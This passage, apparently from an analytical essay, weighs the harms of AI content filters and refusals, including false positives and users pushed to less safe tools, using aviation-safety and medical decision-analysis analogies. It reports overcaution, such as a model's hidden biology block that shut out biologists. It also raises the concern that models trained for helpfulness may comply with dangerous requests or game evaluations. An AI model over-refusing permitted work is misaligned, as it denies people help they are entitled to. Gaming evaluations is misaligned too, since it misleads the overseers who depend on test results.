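| The filter blocks 0.4% of harmless requests instead of 5% | 0.18 |
| 95% of blocked attackers succeed elsewhere instead of half | 22 |
| 10 of the million requests are malicious instead of 100 | 22 |

A developer can estimate the two blocking rates by testing, but usually has to guess how many users move elsewhere and what happens to them there. If the displaced share could be anywhere from 5% to 50%, and the added harm from 0.001 to 0.05 units, the break-even point could be anywhere from about 0.06 to 28.

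A filter that is better than no filter may still be the wrong choice. Suppose the selective filter, which blocks only 0.4% of harmless requests, catches 80% of attackers, while the strict one catches 90%. The selective filter stops 40 attacks and adds about 8 stolen accounts. The strict filter stops five more attacks but adds 92 more stolen accounts, so it is better only if each attacker would steal more than about 18 accounts. If each would steal ten, the strict filter saves a net 350 accounts compared with no filter, and the selective one saves 392.

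### When one success could be a catastrophe

A rare disaster can dominate the average harm per malicious success. Suppose the same error rates apply to a filter on a subject where misuse could cause a catastrophe that counts as 10 million units. If one malicious success in 100,000 leads to the catastrophe, the average harm is at least 100 units, and even the strict filter's extra false positives are worth accepting. At one in a million, the catastrophe contributes 10 units, which favours the selective filter. At one in 100 million, it contributes 0.1 units, which alone doesn't justify either filter.

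Nobody can measure these probabilities by counting past catastrophes, so the decision depends on a guess that could easily be wrong by a factor of a thousand. Anthropic's broad block on biology depended on this kind of judgement.

An evaluator who counts the remote disasters a filter might prevent has no good reason to ignore those that blocked requests might have averted. A refused scientist, for example, might have been working on a vaccine. If each malicious success carries a one-in-a-million risk of catastrophe, the strict filter prevents 450 units of expected catastrophic harm. Blocking harmless requests would cancel out that benefit if about one in a billion of them would have averted an equally large disaster.

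There is still an argument for leaning towards caution. A refusal usually only delays research, since the scientist can try another model or work without one, while nobody can recall a pathogen after its release. This argument is weaker during an outbreak, when delay kills people. It also doesn't justify blocking school questions about giraffes, however bad the catastrophe would be.

### Child seats on aircraft

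The US Federal Aviation Administration did this accounting in 2005, when it decided not to require child seats for infants on aircraft. Shackelford's *FAA decides not to mandate use of child safety seats on aircraft* (2005) quotes the agency's head, Marion Blakey, who encouraged parents to use the seats but said that requiring extra tickets could force some families to drive, which would put too many of them at risk.

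The FAA's 2011 update, which estimated 72 added deaths for one infant saved, gives values for nearly every term in the formula. Over ten years, about 80 million family trips would include an infant. The agency expected families to drive instead on 14% of those trips, covering 6.4 billion miles at 11.3 deaths per billion miles. That is about 6 deaths per million diverted trips. The estimate omits the deaths these families would avoid by not flying, but at the agency's recent rate of 0.3 deaths per 100 million airline occupants, that is about a tenth of one death.

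The agency estimated the road risk fairly carefully. It began with 11.4 deaths per billion miles on interstate highways, then doubled the figure because the families would have twice as many people in the car as average. It reduced the result slightly because back seats are safer, and then by almost half because parents with children on board drink less and drive more slowly. A small addition for pedestrians and cyclists brought the estimate to 11.3.

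Child seats could have saved three infants in 32 years, and none since 1994. The FAA argued that the rule would still be a bad one if its estimates were five times too high. The arithmetic supports this, since a fifth of 72 is about 14, which is still more than three.

But nobody measured how many families would drive instead of fly. UCSF's *Airline infant safety seat rule could cause more deaths than it prevents* (2003) reports that paediatricians in California and Washington state also concluded that the rule would probably cause more deaths than it prevented if just 5 to 10% of families switched to driving. That break-even point is much higher than the roughly one in 500 implied by the FAA's figures, but still below the 14% that the agency assumed.

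The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates accidents, wanted the seats to be required. AviationPros' *FAA Decides Children Under 2 Won't Need Plane Tickets* quotes its acting chairman, Mark Rosenker, objecting that crews stow even the coffee pots for take-off while infants can go unrestrained. His objection is fair as to the risk on board, but it doesn't address the FAA's point about the roads.

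### Baggage screening after the September 2001 attacks

*The Impact of Post-9/11 Airport Security Measures* (Blalock, Kadiyali and Simon, 2007) measured how many passengers baggage screening drove away. Before the attacks, only about 5% of checked bags were screened. Congress then required the new Transportation Security Administration (TSA) to screen all of them by the end of 2002. Airports started on different dates, so the researchers could compare those that had begun with those that had not.

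Baggage screening reduced the number of passengers starting a journey by about 6%, and by about 9% at the 50 busiest airports. On trips of under 500 miles from those airports, where driving is easiest, the number fell by about 16%. Passengers changing planes do not go through screening again, and their numbers on the same flights did not fall. Changes in fares and timetables didn't explain the result.

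A drop of this size is plausible. The researchers put the full cost of a typical trip, including the traveller's time, at $330. An extra half-hour at the airport would add $12.50, or 3.8%, and earlier studies of how travellers respond to prices imply that this would reduce demand by about 6%. The researchers guessed the half-hour because they couldn't find a measurement of the delay.

They then estimated the road deaths. A 6.3% fall meant 3.2 million fewer trips in the last quarter of 2002, each averaging 2.7 flights. In a separate study, the same researchers had found about 15 more driving deaths for every million fewer boardings. Multiplying these figures gives roughly 129 additional driving deaths in the quarter.

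This number is much less certain than the fall in passengers, and the researchers call it very rough. The 15 deaths per million come from the period after the attacks, when many people were also afraid to fly. Simon told The Cornell Daily Sun (2005) that the team could not tell whether people drove because of fear or the hassle of security. The calculation also applies the whole decline to the last quarter of 2002, although more than 150 airports had not begun screening bags by 19 November, and the researchers assumed that those airports started on 1 January. So 129 is better read as an estimate for a quarter in which every airport was screening bags.

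Schneier (2013), in *Excess Automobile Deaths as a Result of 9/11*, quotes a better-known figure of 500 or more extra road deaths a year, which is about what four such quarters would produce. Applying it to every year of a decade assumes that travellers never get used to screening and that airports never make it quicker. By the end of 2003, seven airports had already moved their baggage machines out of passengers' way, so baggage screening took none of their time.

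The study doesn't estimate how many deaths screening prevented, so it can't show whether the policy saved lives overall. To offset 129 road deaths a quarter, screening would have to prevent the loss of one airliner with 129 people on board every three months. Blalock and colleagues also estimated that airlines lost about $1.1 billion in revenue, but a financial loss doesn't belong in the safety total.

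The TSA did not accept that it should count road deaths either. In explaining its later policy on body scanners, the agency called it "unclear" how the risk from motor vehicles should influence screening decisions, according to the magazine Reason. It said it should pursue the most effective reasonable measures to protect aircraft, whatever the risks of other transport. The FAA had counted those same road risks when it rejected the child-seat rule. A road death is the same loss whichever agency's policy contributes to it, but the TSA is responsible only for what happens to the plane.

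### Stating how much a false positive matters

Medical researchers have a standard method, decision curve analysis, for making the weight on false positives explicit. They ask how likely a disease must be before a test or treatment is worth its harms. *Extensions to decision curve analysis* gives the example of a man who would accept a biopsy only if his risk of prostate cancer were at least 20%. Of every five men at 20% risk, one has cancer and four would have an unnecessary biopsy. If the man is undecided at that risk, he must consider one missed cancer as bad as four unnecessary biopsies.

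With $p_t$ for this threshold probability, $n$ for the number of patients, and $TP$ and $FP$ for the numbers of true and false positives, the net benefit of a test is

$$\text{net benefit} = \frac{TP}{n} - \frac{FP}{n} \times \frac{p_t}{1-p_t}$$

The last fraction is the weight on a false positive. *Development and validation of prediction models for diabetic retinopathy* explains that at a threshold of 10%, a false positive counts one ninth as much as a true positive. It also compares its models with the simple policies of treating everybody and treating nobody. Treating nobody always has a net benefit of zero.

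The email filters can go through the same calculation, with "block" in place of "treat". The table gives the net benefit per million requests.

| False positives that count as much as one missed attacker | Strict filter | Selective filter | Block everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | −10 | 72 | −1,900 |
| 1,000 | 40 | 76 | −900 |
| 10,000 | 85 | 80 | 0 |

Blocking everything catches all 100 attackers, but it leaves the system as unusable as an office with a sealed door. Even if one missed attacker counts as much as 10,000 false positives, blocking everything does no better than having no filter. The strict filter does better than the selective one once a missed attacker counts as much as about 4,600 false positives.

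The harm accounting can supply the weight. A false positive costs $dh$ on average, leaving out help denied, and a true positive saves $fH$, so the weight is

$$w = \frac{dh}{fH}$$

If attackers steal ten accounts each, this is 0.002 divided by 5, or one in 2,500, and the selective filter wins.

An evaluator who is unsure of the weight can show results for a range of weights. *A reproducible open-data framework for interpretable breast cancer diagnosis and cytopathology education* does this for thresholds from 5% to 95%, but its researchers decided in advance to interpret only those from 5% to 30%. A missed cancer counts about 19 times as much as an unnecessary referral at the 5% threshold and about 2.3 times as much at 30%. Choosing the range beforehand makes it harder to pick a weight that makes the product look good. Readers who prefer a different weight can also find the result for it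 on the curve, which they can't do with a single combined score for refusals.

Using net benefit still requires judgement. *Decision curve analysis apropos of choice of preferable treatment positioning* points out that the gains and losses are unknown in most applications and impossible to measure. The formula also gives every false positive the same weight, so the student with the essay counts the same as the teacher with the intruder. Separate curves for different kinds of request would partly correct this.

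### What an evaluation should report

An AI developer's safety report should give outsiders enough information to do this arithmetic for themselves. That would take four sets of results:

- **Both error rates, by user group.** Relevant groups include languages, professions, and verified and unverified users. An overall rate can look low while one profession loses nearly everything, as biologists did with Fable 5.
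- **Task completion with and without the control.** Evaluators could give the same harmless tasks to two randomly chosen groups of testers, one with the control and one without. They should record who finishes, how long it takes and how good the result is, so that delay, repeated effort and worse answers show up along with refusals.
- **What users do after a block.** Logs can show whether people reword the request, accept a weaker model or leave. To find out where they went, somebody has to ask a sample of them.
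- **Harm on the substitute.** Experts could send the blocked harmless requests to the tools that users name and grade the answers for dangerous mistakes. Sending malicious test requests to the same tools would show how often a blocked attacker could succeed there.

The tests should cover the product people actually use. *Measuring Refusal Quality Without Rewarding Blanket Refusals* recommends testing the whole configured system, including its filters and added instructions, and repeating the tests when the version changes. It also recommends that evaluators state their uncertainty.

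For most subjects, a developer could also learn from its own updates by introducing a new classifier to randomly chosen groups of customers on different dates and comparing the groups, much as the researchers compared US airports. Where a single malicious success could be catastrophic, it should instead use testers with known identities and harmless tasks.

### What Anthropic and OpenAI say about refusing

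Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026), the company's account of how it wants its models to behave, states that unhelpfulness is "never trivially 'safe'". Anthropic considers the risk of Claude being too cautious just as real as the risk of Claude being harmful. The document lists direct downsides of refusing, such as failing to provide useful information, and indirect ones, such as damage to Anthropic's reputation and to the case that safety and helpfulness are compatible. The list doesn't mention users who move to a less safe tool.

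Anthropic wants Claude to weigh eight factors when a request could cause harm, but doesn't give them numerical weights. The factors include the probability and severity of the harm, and whether Claude's answer would make any difference, which $f$ represents in the accounting.

Anthropic also suggests imagining that 1,000 people have sent the same message. If they ask which household chemicals make a dangerous gas when combined, Claude should probably answer, because most of them are probably curious or want to avoid an accident, and the information is easy to find. But Anthropic adds that some tasks are so dangerous that Claude should decline even if only one user in a million could use them to harm others. If we use the email filter's figures for displacement, refusing a million people to stop one attacker would be worthwhile if that attacker would otherwise do more than about 4,000 units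 of harm. A weapon that could kill thousands of people easily exceeds that threshold.

For a few subjects, including weapons capable of mass casualties, Anthropic tells Claude not to weigh harms and benefits at all. It accepts that these hard constraints will occasionally lead to the wrong decision, in exchange for reliability. Refusing is always compatible with every hard constraint, just as a system that does nothing satisfies most safety properties. But Anthropic notes that refusing may still conflict with Claude's other priorities, so its specification also includes reasons not to make a system safe by making it unusable.

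Some of the guidance would reduce the harm from refusals. Claude should always tell users what it can't help with, so they can look elsewhere, and should give basic safety information when a life is at risk. It should also make clear when it is deliberately giving less than its best answer. Five months after publishing this guidance, Anthropic launched Fable 5 with its hidden restriction.

OpenAI's equivalent document, the *Model Spec* (October 2025 version), says models should follow instructions except in specific categories that require a refusal or a safe completion. OpenAI describes harmful instructions as a direct conflict between empowering the user and preventing harm. Its *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) says the company imposes rules that could limit intellectual freedom only when it believes they are necessary. This approach treats refusal mainly as a limit on freedom,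 while Anthropic calls excessive caution a risk in its own right.

OpenAI has since revised the Spec. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026), the August changes mostly concern teenagers, unsupported premises and clarity about what models can do. Releasebot's *OpenAI Models Updates & Release Notes* (2026) lists another revision in October, which covers human intent and oversight, among other subjects.

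These documents are weak evidence of what users experience. *SpecEval* (2025) audited 16 models against their developers' published rules. The best Anthropic model tested, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, followed Anthropic's rules 84% of the time on average, and GPT-4.1 followed OpenAI's 79% of the time. Newer models may do better, but even a model that followed its developer's guidance on refusals perfectly could sit behind a filter that stopped the user from getting an answer. OpenAI points out that its Spec describes the model and not the entire product, and Fable 5's biology block came from separate classifiers.

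### Revenue, unsafe compliance and unseen displacement

A company that sells access to a model has a financial reason to describe lost customers as a danger to the public. Anthropic says it needs Claude to be helpful in order to operate as a company. OpenAI says it intends to optimise answers for the user's benefit and not for revenue, but outsiders can't easily check a company's intentions.

This accounting makes it harder for a company to present lost sales as a safety cost, because it counts only harm. If a blocked user moves to an equally safe rival, the company loses money but no harm is added. To claim a safety cost, the company has to show that somebody came to harm, or probably would. It could still exaggerate how dangerous its rivals are, so the figures for harm from rival products should come from people who don't work for the company.

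A more serious worry is that rewarding helpfulness will teach models to comply with dangerous requests. There is some evidence for this. The later version of GPT-3.5 Turbo refused fewer harmful prompts as well as fewer harmless ones, and OpenAI's safe-completion reward can allow minor violations.

Evaluators can reduce this risk by setting a limit on severe failures first and comparing lost usefulness only among the systems that meet it. Developers will still train their models to do well on any evaluation that affects their reputation, so evaluators need new harmful prompts that the developers haven't seen. Even then, a test can only find the kinds of harmful answer it was designed to detect, and a model that has learned to please might fail in some other way.

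Displacement is also hard to observe, particularly when people leave for another company's product. Some of it appears in a developer's own records, like the quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions that started in a mode that bypasses permissions. For the rest, an evaluator can calculate how much displacement it would take to change the decision. If attackers steal ten accounts each, the strict email filter is better than none unless more than 90% of blocked harmless users move to something less safe, so a rough survey would be enough to decide. If attackers steal one account each, the limit falls to 9%, and the survey would have to be much more accurate.

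Harm to users who switch to a substitute is harder to measure because it may be rare. If researchers followed 300 displaced users and none lost an account, they could be reasonably confident only that the true rate was below about 1%, the rate assumed in the example. To lower that limit to 0.1%, they would have to follow about 3,000 users and again find no losses. Until researchers measure the rate that precisely, an evaluation should use a range of plausible values. Leaving displacement out, as the TSA did with road deaths, amounts to assuming that it does no harm.
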